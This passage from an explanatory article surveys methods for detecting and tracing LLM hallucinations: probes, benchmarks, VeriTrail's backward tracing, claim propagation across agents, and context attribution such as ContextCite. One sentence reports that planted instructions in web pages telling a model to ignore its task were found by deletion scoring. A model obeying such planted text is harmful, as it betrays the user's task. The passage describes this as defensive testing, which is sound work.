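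The LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Obeso and colleagues also had the models answer short factual questions, and stopped any answer in which a token's probe score passed a threshold. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B got about 21 of every 100 questions right and 55 wrong. With it, the model got about 10 right and 9 wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. They consider this unfit for real use because it discards about half of the correct answers.

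Errors about relations are also harder to flag. If a text wrongly says that the startups bought Norvik, every name in it is real and the error is in how they are related. Other researchers train probes to detect whether an answer came from the input or from memory, or whether the model had settled on it before writing out its reasoning. These properties concern how the model arrived at a claim, not how uncertain it is about it.

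### How the signals hold up across tasks

Each of these studies used its own models and data, so their scores are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with the same responses, samples and labels for every detector. The detectors score whole responses, and GPT-4o-mini labelled which ones were hallucinated. The table shows AUROC scores for six detectors on responses by Llama-3.1-8B. "Asked if false" is the probability that the model gives to "false" when asked to judge its own answer, and SAPLMA is a supervised probe.

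| Detector | Question answering | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Asked if false | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
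| SAPLMA probe | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The probe scores highest in every column here, but not on every model. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, SelfCheckGPT beat it on summaries by 0.70 to 0.57, and asking the model beat it on code by 0.77 to 0.73. Text-only, probability-based and activation-based detectors all averaged about 0.66 across tasks on that model, so access to the network's internals helps only with a good method for reading them.

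Summaries are the hardest task, and no detector scored above 0.70 on them with any of the four main models. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to check a long report this way.

The weakest scores may overstate how well the detectors work. Of the more than 500 values in the main results, over 30 are within 0.02 of 0.5, but none is below it. Detectors that do no better than chance should score below 0.5 about half the time. Li and colleagues may have reversed the scores that fell below 0.5, reporting 0.48 as 0.52, for example. If so, a value of 0.52 could come from a detector with no information.

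Semantic entropy's results also depend heavily on the setup. Its AUROC on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B is 0.51 here but 0.85 in the work of Obeso and colleagues, who used harder problems, drew ten samples instead of five, and extracted the final answers before clustering them.

HALT's results against SelfCheckGPT vary just as widely. HALT scored 0.90 to SelfCheckGPT's 0.65 on questions about Wikipedia passages, but trailed 0.65 to 0.91 on conversational questions and 0.59 to 0.68 on news summaries.

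Those differences concern whether a method suits a task. OpenHalDet doesn't show whether a trained detector also works on new material, because Li and colleagues trained the supervised detectors afresh on part of each dataset. Obeso and colleagues did test this. Their probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialized probes on short answers, but probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind specialized probes on long text, however much short-answer data they got.

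A detector's performance drops more when it is given log-probabilities from a different language model than the one used in its training. When Shapiro and colleagues tested the Llama-trained version of HALT on Qwen's log-probabilities, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540. The Qwen-trained version fell from 0.627 to 0.51 on Llama's, about the same as random guessing at 0.507.

### When only the finished text is left

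A finished report usually comes without a log of the probabilities and activations behind it. Someone with the original weights and prompt can recompute both, apart from rounding errors, by running the text through the network once. They can also sample new continuations from any point in the text, or question the model about a sentence.

How certain a model is of a claim depends on the prompt as much as on the weights. If Norvik's source was in the prompt, the network probably gave the "two" in claim 1 a probability close to 1. Without the source, the number of purchases is a guess, so the same network gives "two" a lower probability and a correct claim looks doubtful.

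For a closed model, the examiner has to have a different network read the text. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models and had each model read the others' answers. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. HALT's main results were also obtained this way, with Llama reading test responses from many sources.

When a second model reads a text and scores its claims, the scores reflect that model's uncertainty, not the writing model's. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, larger reading models did better, and every reading model did worse on texts by larger writing models. They suggest that larger writing models state true facts that a smaller reading model lacks. A reading model's score is therefore closer to a judgement of plausibility. It can help with deciding which claims to check, but it is poor evidence of the writing model's uncertainty.

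### Errors without doubt

Even a perfect measure of the writer's doubt wouldn't show whether a claim is false. The ten continuations for the price of the startups would score 1.28 even if Norvik had in fact paid $40 million. A false claim with low measured doubt is worse, because nothing draws attention to it. Suppose the source has a confusing sentence about a purchase agreed in 2020 and completed in 2021, and the model wrongly counts that purchase every time. All ten samples then have three purchases, the semantic entropy is 0, and the token "three" has a high probability.

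*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a way to find only confabulations, a subset of hallucinations. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined the errors that semantic entropy misses, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. They don't become rarer as models grow, and may become more frequent. All four types of detector in the study, including those that don't rely on sampling, had clear weaknesses on these errors.

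The trivia results of Obeso and colleagues give a rough estimate of how common such errors are. Their filter kept only correct answers that the model gave five times out of five, so semantic entropy on those questions should be close to 0. Semantic entropy can therefore miss a wrong answer only if the model repeats it just as consistently. If all the correct questions scored exactly 0, an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B would mean that about 38% of the wrong ones also scored 0. For Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.91, the share would be 18%. The true shares are probably lower, since some correct questions will have scored slightly above 0, but the larger model seems to make more of these consistent errors.

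*Too Consistent to Detect* found that a probe using a second model improved detection. The second model helps because it may be uncertain where the model that wrote the text was not. It can't help with errors that both models make, and models trained on similar text may share many of them.

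## Following a claim back through recorded intermediate steps

Measures of doubt matter most when there is nothing to compare a claim with. If a system writes in stages and someone keeps the intermediate texts, a claim can be compared with those. Suppose the software that summarizes forty news articles about Norvik merges the summaries in groups of ten into four digests, then writes the answer from the digests. The false "three purchases" could have entered in any of the forty summaries, in a digest or in the answer itself.

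Error localization means finding the step where an unsupported claim first appeared. The provenance of a supported claim is its path back through the intermediate texts to a source. Metropolitansky and Larson, of Microsoft Research, built VeriTrail to find both. A system that retrieves passages and writes its answer in one step has less need of such a tool, because only that step could have introduced an error.

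In a staged system, comparing the answer with each intermediate text in turn isn't enough. It takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of texts, and it fails when a claim combines several of them. If one digest has two purchases and another has a third, neither alone supports "three purchases".

### How VeriTrail checks a claim

VeriTrail represents the log as a directed graph. Each text is a node, and an arrow leads from text $u$ to text $v$ if the step that wrote $v$ had $u$ in its input. The inputs of $v$ are therefore

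$$\mathrm{src}(v) = \{u : (u,v) \in E\}$$

where $E$ is the set of arrows. No arrows lead to the original articles, which VeriTrail treats as the truth, and none lead out of the answer. Each text also has a stage number. In the Norvik system, the articles are stage 1, the summaries stage 2, the digests stage 3 and the answer stage 4, which makes 85 texts in all.

VeriTrail uses Claimify to extract the claims from the answer. It then takes each claim separately and works backward in rounds, starting with the texts that the last step received:

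1. A program splits the texts into sentences and numbers them. A model returns the numbers of the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false, along with a summary of what they contain. The program discards any number that doesn't exist, so every sentence in the evidence is real. The summary has no such protection, because a model writes it.
2. A model reads the evidence and gives a verdict of "fully supported", "not fully supported" or, if the evidence is ambiguous or conflicting, "inconclusive". It reads summaries instead of the selected sentences, because a sentence like "He served as its CEO" is unclear alone. For an original source, it reads the whole text. If the first step found no evidence, the verdict is "not fully supported".
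3. After "fully supported" or "inconclusive", VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of the texts that yielded evidence. After "not fully supported", it moves back to the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the first step overlooked something.
4. The process ends when it has traced the evidence to original sources, when it runs out of texts, or when it reaches $q$ "not fully supported" verdicts in a row. The user chooses $q$.

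If the final verdict is "not fully supported", VeriTrail finds the last round in which the claim had full support. The error stage is the stage of the texts that supplied the evidence in that round, because those texts contain the claim but their inputs don't support it. If the first $q$ verdicts were all "not fully supported", the error stage is the answer itself. If the claim never had full support but some verdicts were inconclusive, VeriTrail names no stage.

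### The Norvik claims in a staged summary

Suppose article 7 reports the two startup purchases, and article 23 reports that Norvik held talks about buying a rival in 2020. Both summaries are accurate, but the third digest turns the talks into a purchase. None of the texts mentions a price. With $q = 3$, a VeriTrail that makes no mistakes would give these results:

| Claim | Round 1: digests | Round 2: summaries | Round 3: articles | Outcome |
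|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik bought two startups in 2020 | Supported by the first digest | Supported by the summary of article 7 | Supported by article 7 | Supported, with a path to article 7 |
| Norvik made three purchases in 2020 | Supported by the first and third digests together | Not supported | Not supported | Error stage 3, the digests |
| The startups cost $40 million | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | Error stage 4, the answer |

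To check the first claim, VeriTrail reads 15 of the 84 texts that precede the answer: four digests, the ten summaries used to write the first digest, and article 7. To check the claim about the price, it reads all 84, because after each verdict against the claim it goes on to read every input of the texts it has just checked. With $q = 1$, VeriTrail would have stopped after the four digests.

VeriTrail's result for "three purchases" is correct but imprecise. It identifies the stage and lists sentences from two digests, but someone still has to read both to see that the error is in the third.

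### Tests on books and news

Metropolitansky and Larson built their own test sets because they found none that kept every intermediate text. One of these, FABLES+, has summaries of 22 books that average about 118,000 tokens each. The software that produced the summaries worked in the same four stages as the Norvik example. People judged that 14% of the 734 claims in the summaries were not fully supported.

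DiverseSumm+ contains answers that a system called GraphRAG wrote to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG extracts people, organizations and relationships from the articles, summarizes what it found about each, writes reports on groups of related items and composes an answer from the reports. The graph behind each answer had about 114,000 texts. Of 560 claims, 26% were not fully supported.

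The main comparison is with a retrieval method that gives the same model, GPT-4o, the source passages most similar to a claim, with the same verdict instructions. Two other models read the sources directly, although GPT-4.1 Mini could fit only about 80% of the news articles. In the table, "flags correct" is precision on unsupported claims and "errors caught" is recall, all in percent.

| Method | Books: macro-F1 | Books: flags correct | Books: errors caught | News: macro-F1 | News: flags correct | News: errors caught |
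|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, $q = 1$ | 74.0 | 44.1 | 86.5 | 76.6 | 55.1 | 89.8 |
| VeriTrail, $q = 3$ | 84.5 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval | 69.6 | 39.6 | 69.8 | 75.1 | 66.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, direct | 60.7 | 68.0 | 17.7 | 62.9 | 60.7 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 61.1 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 49.8 | 29.4 | 70.1 |

With $q = 1$, VeriTrail stops at the first verdict against a claim. It catches most errors this way, but on the book data more than half of its flags are wrong, partly because the model selecting evidence can miss a supporting sentence. With $q = 3$, VeriTrail can look further back and recover from such a miss, so its flags are much more reliable.

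However, this approach catches fewer errors, probably because each extra round is another chance to accept a claim by mistake. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed such mistakes and often found invalid inferences. In one, the model accepted that a character was eager to see "her husband" again, although the evidence only showed that she looked forward to the reunion.

On the news questions, VeriTrail with $q = 3$ caught slightly fewer errors than plain retrieval, so its higher macro-F1 comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. It's also unclear which setting is best for news. On a random subset with about a third of the news claims, macro-F1 was 80.7 with $q = 1$, 76.9 with $q = 3$ and 74.6 with $q = 5$, whereas $q = 3$ beat $q = 1$ in the full results. The human labels are uncertain too. The five annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, and one of the paper's two authors decided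 the label for 19% of the claims.

Tracing contributes less to these scores than one might expect. In another test on the subset, Metropolitansky and Larson kept the backward rounds but used similarity search over 15 texts in place of the model that selects sentences.

| Method | Books: macro-F1 | News: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing, with a model selecting sentences (VeriTrail, $q = 1$) | 69.2 | 81.2 |
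| Tracing, with similarity search | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| Similarity search on the sources only | 66.6 | 72.2 |

Having a model select the sentences helped on both sets, but tracing helped only on the news. For a book summary, then, the main reason to keep the log is to find out which step introduced an error.

With GPT-4o and $q = 3$, VeriTrail cost $1.20 per book claim and $2.12 per news claim. Retrieval cost $0.12 and $0.04, and human annotators cost $1.65 and $2.41. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash with $q = 1$ reduced VeriTrail's cost to $0.09 and $0.14. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at reading a long source directly.

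The human labels cover only the claims in the final texts, so the scores measure VeriTrail's verdicts but not its error stages. The error stages are probably less reliable, because they also depend on its verdicts on the intermediate steps. If VeriTrail had missed the third Norvik digest in round 1, it would still have rejected "three purchases", but it would have wrongly traced the error to the answer.

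### Errors that pass between agents

A research agent usually goes through several rounds of planning, searching and taking notes before it writes a report. Commercial agents generally don't provide a structured log of these steps, so Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed one from the steps shown on the agents' web pages. Such a log can include only what the developer chooses to display.

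The DeepHalluBench benchmark checks both the claims and the planned steps in an agent's logs. It first compares a claim in the report with the documents that the claim cites. If they don't support it, the benchmark searches everything else the agent retrieved. If it finds support there, it counts the claim as misattributed, and otherwise as fabricated. For claims in the agent's notes, which often have no citation, it searches all the retrieved documents and then the earlier claims that passed the check, since a note may draw on previous findings.

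A planned step counts as propagation if it is reasonable in itself but builds on an earlier hallucinated claim. For example, an agent that falsely noted that Norvik had bought a rival might then search for the price of the deal. The table shows the rates for six agents on 100 questions.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Planned steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
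| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not scored |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the questions because two open agents did badly on them and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

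They name propagation as one of the main causes of failure, yet by their measure it affects fewer than 2% of planned steps. Both could be true, because the measure leaves out errors that pass directly from the notes to the report. If an agent copies a fabricated note into its report, the copy counts as another fabrication rather than as propagation. One misdirected early search can also spoil much of the work that follows.

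The benchmark also counts requirements in the question that no planned step addressed. The Salesforce agent missed 28.5% of the requirements and OpenAI's missed 4.2%. Checking whether the report's claims are supported would not reveal these omissions.

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) followed individual claims through chains of five agents. All the claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and were labeled "not enough info", meaning the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. Each agent had to write a short "verified" summary for the next one, although it received no new evidence.

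In one condition, agents passed on only their text. In the other, they passed on a structured record with the claim, its support status, its source, any evidence and its history. An entailment classifier then tested whether each version and the original claim still implied each other. Cao and Dou also measured added detail, the share of a version's statements that neither the original claim nor the evidence supports.

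| Chain | Same meaning after agent 1 | Same meaning after agent 5 | Added detail after agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model five times, text only | 74.7% | 62.7% | 31.1% |
| Five different models, text only | 93.5% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| One model five times, with record | 98.1% | 97.0% | 2.1% |
| Five different models, with record | 100% | 95.7% | 2.9% |

When the same model did all the rewriting, the first agent changed the meaning of a quarter of the claims, and the next four together changed only another 12%. In the mixed chain, the share of claims with the same meaning fell most when Mistral 7B rewrote the text from Llama 3.1 8B, from 79.3% to 41.6%. Mistral always came fourth, so the cause could be the model, its position or the text it received.

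Cao and Dou think the claims stayed stable because the record included provenance information. But the embeddings of the claims in the mixed chain didn't change at all over the first three agents, which suggests that those agents copied the text. Agents may copy a claim because the form has a field for it, regardless of what the other fields contain. Testing the same form without the support status and source would distinguish between the two explanations, but Cao and Dou leave tests of individual components to future work.

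Copying a claim doesn't make it better supported. If the label survives, though, the final agent can identify the claim as unsupported. In the mixed chain, Mistral returned a complete record only 64.6% of the time.

### Naming the step at fault

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) starts from a user's complaint about an AI assistant. A model condenses the complaint into one sentence of the form "Expected X but got Y". A second model call reads the log backward from the assistant's reply to find the earliest step whose output contains the error but whose input doesn't. VeriTrail's rule follows the same logic, but TRACE applies it to the whole log at once.

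For comparison, Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that judges every step in a separate call and gives it one of five labels. Here they are with Norvik examples, some of which add an imaginary fact sheet between the digests and the answer:

| Label | Meaning | Norvik example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | The input is correct and the output is wrong | The third digest turns talks with a rival into a purchase |
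| Propagated | The input is already wrong and the output repeats the error | The fact sheet copies the purchase from the digest |
| Amplified | The output makes a small error worse | The fact sheet makes the rival Norvik's largest competitor |
| Transformed | The output contains a different kind of error | The answer turns the invented purchase into a wrong total of three |
| None | Neither input nor output contains the error | The summary of article 23 |

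On ten logs of 14 or 15 steps, judging each step in a separate call found the step at fault in two logs, and reading the whole log in a single call found it in four. Zhao and colleagues explain that every step after the first faulty one also contains the error, so each looks faulty when judged alone. That is plausible, but a difference of two logs is weak evidence, and each separate call did include the full log for reference.

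Across the test set of 60 logs, the single reading reportedly found the right step in 72.7%. No whole number of logs out of 60 gives that percentage, so some logs may be missing from the count. The logs were synthetic, and Zhao and colleagues had planted a fault in each.

VeriTrail can't find the fault in TRACE's main example. A company lowered the amount above which invoices need a special review from $50,000 to $25,000, but nobody updated the assistant's instructions. The assistant followed them, and a $45,000 invoice went through without the review. VeriTrail would have labeled the assistant's advice fully supported, because it never checks whether a source is correct. TRACE can attribute the problem to the instructions because the user's complaint provides a standard from outside the log.

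### Whether the model used what it received

Like a citation, a path through the log can't prove that the model used a source. The model may have written "two startups" from its weights even though the first digest supports it. The log is better at ruling a source out. Suppose article 7 did give the price as $40 million, but its summary left the price out, so no digest had it either. With $q = 3$, VeriTrail reaches the article in the third round and correctly labels the claim fully supported. But the step that wrote the answer never saw the price, so the model must have recalled, inferred or guessed it. With $q = 1$, VeriTrail would have rejected the claim and traced the error to the answer, which is wrong about support but closer to how the claim arose. An examiner who wants to know how a claim arose should therefore read the interim verdicts as well as the final one.

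Applying a label such as "propagated" also assumes a cause. A step whose input and output contain the same wrong statement has probably copied it. But if the step also received the confusing article behind the error, it might have made the same mistake independently. In that case, correcting the earlier text would not change the answer.

TRACE relies most heavily on phrases in the model's own reasoning, such as "According to the KB" (the knowledge base), to identify which source shaped a decision. But a model can cite a source that had no effect on its answer.

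Keeping the log does reduce the computation needed for a direct test. An examiner who can run the same model can delete the sentence about the invented purchase from the third digest and repeat only the last step, instead of all 45 steps that produced text. Because the output varies, this takes several runs with the sentence and several without it. If "three purchases" appears only when the sentence is there, the answer depended on it.

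## Testing which source passage the model used

Testing a sentence by rerunning the model takes several runs. An examiner who can read log-probabilities can instead keep the finished answer fixed, delete a passage from the prompt and measure how much less likely the claim becomes. Each deletion takes one pass through the network and requires no new text. This is the simplest form of context attribution, estimating how much each passage in the model's input contributed to a given output. The same method also works on sentences in the model's own reasoning.

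### Deleting one passage at a time

Let $c$ be the wording of the claim, $S$ the set of passages, and $x$ everything else the model had read by then, including the question and the answer so far. The leave-one-out score of passage $s_j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \log p(c \mid S, x) - \log p(c \mid S \setminus \{s_j\}, x)$$

If deleting the article about Norvik's purchases lowers the probability of "two" in claim 1 from 0.9 to 0.3, the article's score is log 3, or 1.10. A score of 0 means that the deletion did not change the probability.

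A score of 0 is easy to misread because a passage that supports the claim can score 0 when another passage repeats its information. Suppose the user supplies three passages. Passage A reports the two purchases, passage B is a reprint of the same article, and passage C describes Norvik's new office. The model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 when A or B is present and 0.1 when both are missing. Deleting any one passage leaves the probability at 0.9, because A or B is still there. All three passages therefore score 0, although the log-probability would drop by 2.20 if the examiner deleted A and B together.

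### Deleting random subsets

*ContextCite* gets around this by deleting passages in random combinations. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the passages to keep. Write $v_j = 1$ if passage $j$ stays and $v_j = 0$ if it goes.
2. Run the network once on the reduced prompt and record the probability $f(v)$ of the original claim.
3. Convert the probability to a logit, $\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, whereas a logit can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
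4. After enough subsets, fit the linear model below. The weight $w_j$ is the score of passage $j$.

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \cdots + w_d v_d$$

The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. *ContextCite* justifies this by observing that a model usually relies on only a few sentences for any one statement. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which reuses the procedure, adds that LASSO can therefore work with fewer deletions than there are passages. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

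The effects of the Norvik duplicates don't add up like that. Passage C has no effect, so the eight possible subsets reduce to four cases. If we ignore the small shrinkage from the penalty, fitting the linear model to all of them gives A and B a weight of 2.20 each, C a weight of 0, and $b = -1.10$.

| Passages kept (with or without C) | Probability of "two" | Actual logit | Linear model's logit |
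|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| A only | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| B only | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.20 | −1.10 |

The predictions are wrong in every row because a sum of weights can't represent "either one is enough". But the weights rank the passages correctly, so they would direct a reader to A and B, while the leave-one-out scores are all 0 and would not direct the reader to any passage. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as a way to approximate leave-one-out scores. That holds when the passages' effects add up, but not here, where two of ContextCite's weights are not 0. *AttriBoT* reduces the compute that leave-one-out needs, for example by using a smaller model to discard most passages before the full model scores the rest.

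In tests on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as deleting those picked by four other methods. One of these methods, which added up the network's attention weights, worked almost as well on Llama but poorly on Phi. This is a fair test of whether the scores predict the effect of deletion, but it can't show that deletion measures the right thing, because the test itself relies on deletion.

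The unit of deletion matters too. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (Du, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used ContextCite to pick the sentences that had most influenced a summary of a meeting. Many of them were uninformative, and they lacked the link between speaker and remark that a reader needs, so a sentence that influences a summary may not be useful as a citation.

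### When the model already knew the answer

Now suppose that Norvik is a well-known firm and that the model would write "two" with probability 0.9 even with no passages. Every row of the table then has the same probability, and both leave-one-out and ContextCite score every passage 0. Those scores are correct if the examiner wants to know whether the model would have made the claim without the passages, but they don't show whether the model read "two" in passage A or recalled it.

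Abbas and colleagues swapped values in the source passages to test whether a model's claims came from the passages or from memory, but the result depended heavily on what they edited. Their first version changed the passages but not the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still contained the year. When they also edited the titles and discarded cases where the question contained the value, the share of claims from memory for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

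The labels also involve judgement. Qwen2.5-14B often reported the false date and then objected to it. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it answered 2029 and added that the date might be an error. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators judged the answers without seeing the labels, and their majority vote matched the labels on 83% of items. Most disagreements were over answers that gave a date and then objected to it.

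Abbas and colleagues used the labels to test how well signals that need less compute identify claims the model made from memory. The best signal compares the entropy at the disputed token with and without the passages. If the model already strongly predicted the value without the passages, adding them changes the entropy little, which suggests the value came from memory. The table shows AUROC scores, with a dash where they did not run the method across all six models.

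| Signal | Range over six models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy at the disputed token | 0.697 to 0.877 | 0.79 |
| Likelihood of the whole sentence, with and without passages | 0.596 to 0.725 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out, largest drop | 0.541 to 0.667 | 0.61 |
| ContextCite with 64 deletions (Qwen2.5-7B only) | 0.507 | – |

Leave-one-out scored 0.541, a little better than chance. On the same claims, ContextCite's result has a 95% interval from 0.413 to 0.605, so it may be no better than guessing.

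Abbas and colleagues argue that this happens because deletion measures how much a passage contributes to a claim's likelihood, not whether the claim came from it. Deleting a passage removes its support for every possible value at once, so the model doesn't have to choose between the passage's value and the one it remembers. It can still produce the same value from the other passages or from memory, so the claim's likelihood drops only a little, whichever source the model originally used.

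Redundant passages can't fully explain the gap, since ContextCite's random subsets are meant to handle them and it did no better. Averaging over the sentence explains part of the gap, because only about one token in a dozen contains the disputed value. The best-performing signal also uses deletion, but it removes all the passages together and measures the effect at one token. The results are therefore evidence against deleting passages one at a time and scoring whole sentences, more than against deletion in general.

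The best-performing signal, the change in entropy at the disputed token, did no better than the entropy there without the passages. Both had an average AUROC of 0.77, excluding the smallest model, which had only six claims from memory. The signal therefore detects whether the model knew the value, which is a poor guide to whether it used that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without the passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of them. Among these 220 claims, the AUROC was only 0.651. Without being told which token to examine, a detector that scored every number in the answer and took the most suspicious one had an AUROC of 0.668, down from 0.760.

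### What deletion is still good for

Editing a source passage tests whether the model would have followed it if it had been different, while deleting the passage tests whether the model would have written the claim without it. Deletion is useful for deciding which documents to supply, or for finding a passage that hijacked the answer. *ContextCite* tested whether it could find such passages by planting instructions in the sources, such as an instruction in a web page to ignore the task. The planted text was the highest-scoring source in more than 95% of cases.

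Deletion also works on more claims, because it doesn't need a value to swap. About 70% of answers in the main question set of Abbas and colleagues contained such a value, but only 16.5% and 21.8% did in their other two sets. Claim 5 of the Norvik text, that hospital software is a good investment, has no value to swap, but an examiner can still delete passages and see whether the model becomes less likely to make the claim.

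Changing the value in every passage can show that a claim came from the passages as a group, but not which one supplied it. Determining whether it came from passage A or an unrelated passage requires deleting a passage or editing one passage at a time. If passages A and B are duplicates, editing only one makes them disagree, and the model's choice between them may not reflect what it did when they matched.

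Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use a passage and still give the same answer after the passage is edited. A deletion score that differs from their label may therefore be right about the original answer.

### Reading the source off the activations

A probe may do better, because it can use the network's activations while the model processes the passage. But it needs training examples whose origin is certain, and these are hard to find. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) uses examples built to have only one possible origin.

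They took 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked out names in each. They used three kinds of prompt to check whether the model could supply each name without the passage. If any prompt worked, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If none did, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The town is called", which the model completed. No example contains a conflict between source and memory, which is the main difference from the edits of Abbas and colleagues.

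The probe has the same form as the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues, but it reads a learned weighted average of the activations from all layers instead of a single layer. It estimates the probability that the model recalled the name. On three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe had a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Some of this performance comes from the wording of the passages, since a classifier that read only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68.

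The probe also reached accuracies of 0.92 to nearly 1 on two outside question sets. However, one set has no passages and the other always has one, so a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would have scored well on both. Brink and colleagues therefore ran three controls on questions that the model could answer from memory.

| What they added to the question | Shortcut that would mislead the probe | Result |
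|---|---|---|
| An unrelated passage | Any passage means "read" | The probe labelled 92% of answers as recalled |
| An unrelated passage containing the answer's exact words | Matching words mean "read" | The probe's score fell to 0.724 |
| The passage that really answers the question | A known fact means "recalled" | The probe labelled 87.1% of answers as read |

The drop in the second row shows that matching words mislead the probe somewhat. A more complex probe fell to 0.541, close to chance, so the simple one was the better choice.

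In the last row, the model knows the fact and also has it in the passage, which is the usual situation when a model cites a source. This is the only row without a correct answer to compare with, because the model could have used either its memory or the passage. The 87.1% is close to the 86.8% of known claims (191 of 220) for which Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages. Two quite different methods suggest that models mostly use the passage when they also know the fact, though the passage conflicted with the model's knowledge in only one of them.

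Brink and colleagues also compared the probe's results with whether the answers were correct. When the model had the answer in memory but was given an irrelevant passage, answers that the probe traced to the passage were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong. When only the passage had the answer, answers traced to memory were about 30% more likely to be wrong. These are relative increases, and they don't show that using the wrong source caused the errors, because a confusing question could lead the model both to use the wrong source and to answer badly. Many answers from the right source were also wrong, so the probe can't replace a support check.

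The method needs access to the model's weights, a new probe for each model, and a claim that centres on a name. Brink and colleagues report that it works poorly when a claim has no clear name to examine, as in claim 5.

### Following influence through a conversation

All these tests assume that the passages are in one prompt next to the answer. An agent's conversation has many turns, and the model often restates a fact several times before answering. Deletion tests then tend to identify the latest restatement as the source. If the agent looked up Norvik's purchases in turn 4, summarized them in turn 8 and answered in turn 12, deleting turn 4 may have little effect on the answer, because the model can copy the number from turn 8.

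Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, respond by repeating the attribution backward. Starting from a claim, their program scores every earlier sentence and keeps the three highest-scoring turns. What happens next depends on who wrote the turn:

- If the user wrote it, or it is a system instruction, the program stops there.
- If the model wrote it, the program treats the whole turn as the new claim and scores what came before it.
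- If a tool returned it, the program goes to the turn in which the model called the tool, and continues from there.

The result is a graph in which each turn has arrows to the turns it depended on. The program drops an arrow if its score is below 85% of the highest score among arrows from the same turn. In an airline example, an agent promised a full refund under the customer's travel insurance. Scoring the promise in one pass pointed to a message confirming the cancellation, which contained nothing about insurance. Following the arrows back led to an earlier decision about eligibility, and from there to the customer's health reason and the booking record.

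To test this, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims in 685 conversations, with a reference graph for each claim. Any attribution method can supply the scores. The table gives results on the longer of their two sets of conversations, averaged over four small open models. "Origins found" is the share of the original turns in the reference graph that the program reached, and "arrows" is the F1 for the dependencies between turns. Both are in percent.

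| Scoring method | Origins found, one pass | Origins found, repeated | Arrows, one pass | Arrows, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 15.4 | 86.9 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| ContextCite | 24.0 | 78.2 | 17.1 | 48.6 |
| Embedding similarity | 39.8 | 76.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

Repeating the attribution helps every method a great deal. Distance alone doesn't explain why a single pass fails. On the shorter conversations, among sources at most four turns away, one pass with attention recovered 65% of those one step back but only 30% of those two or three steps back.

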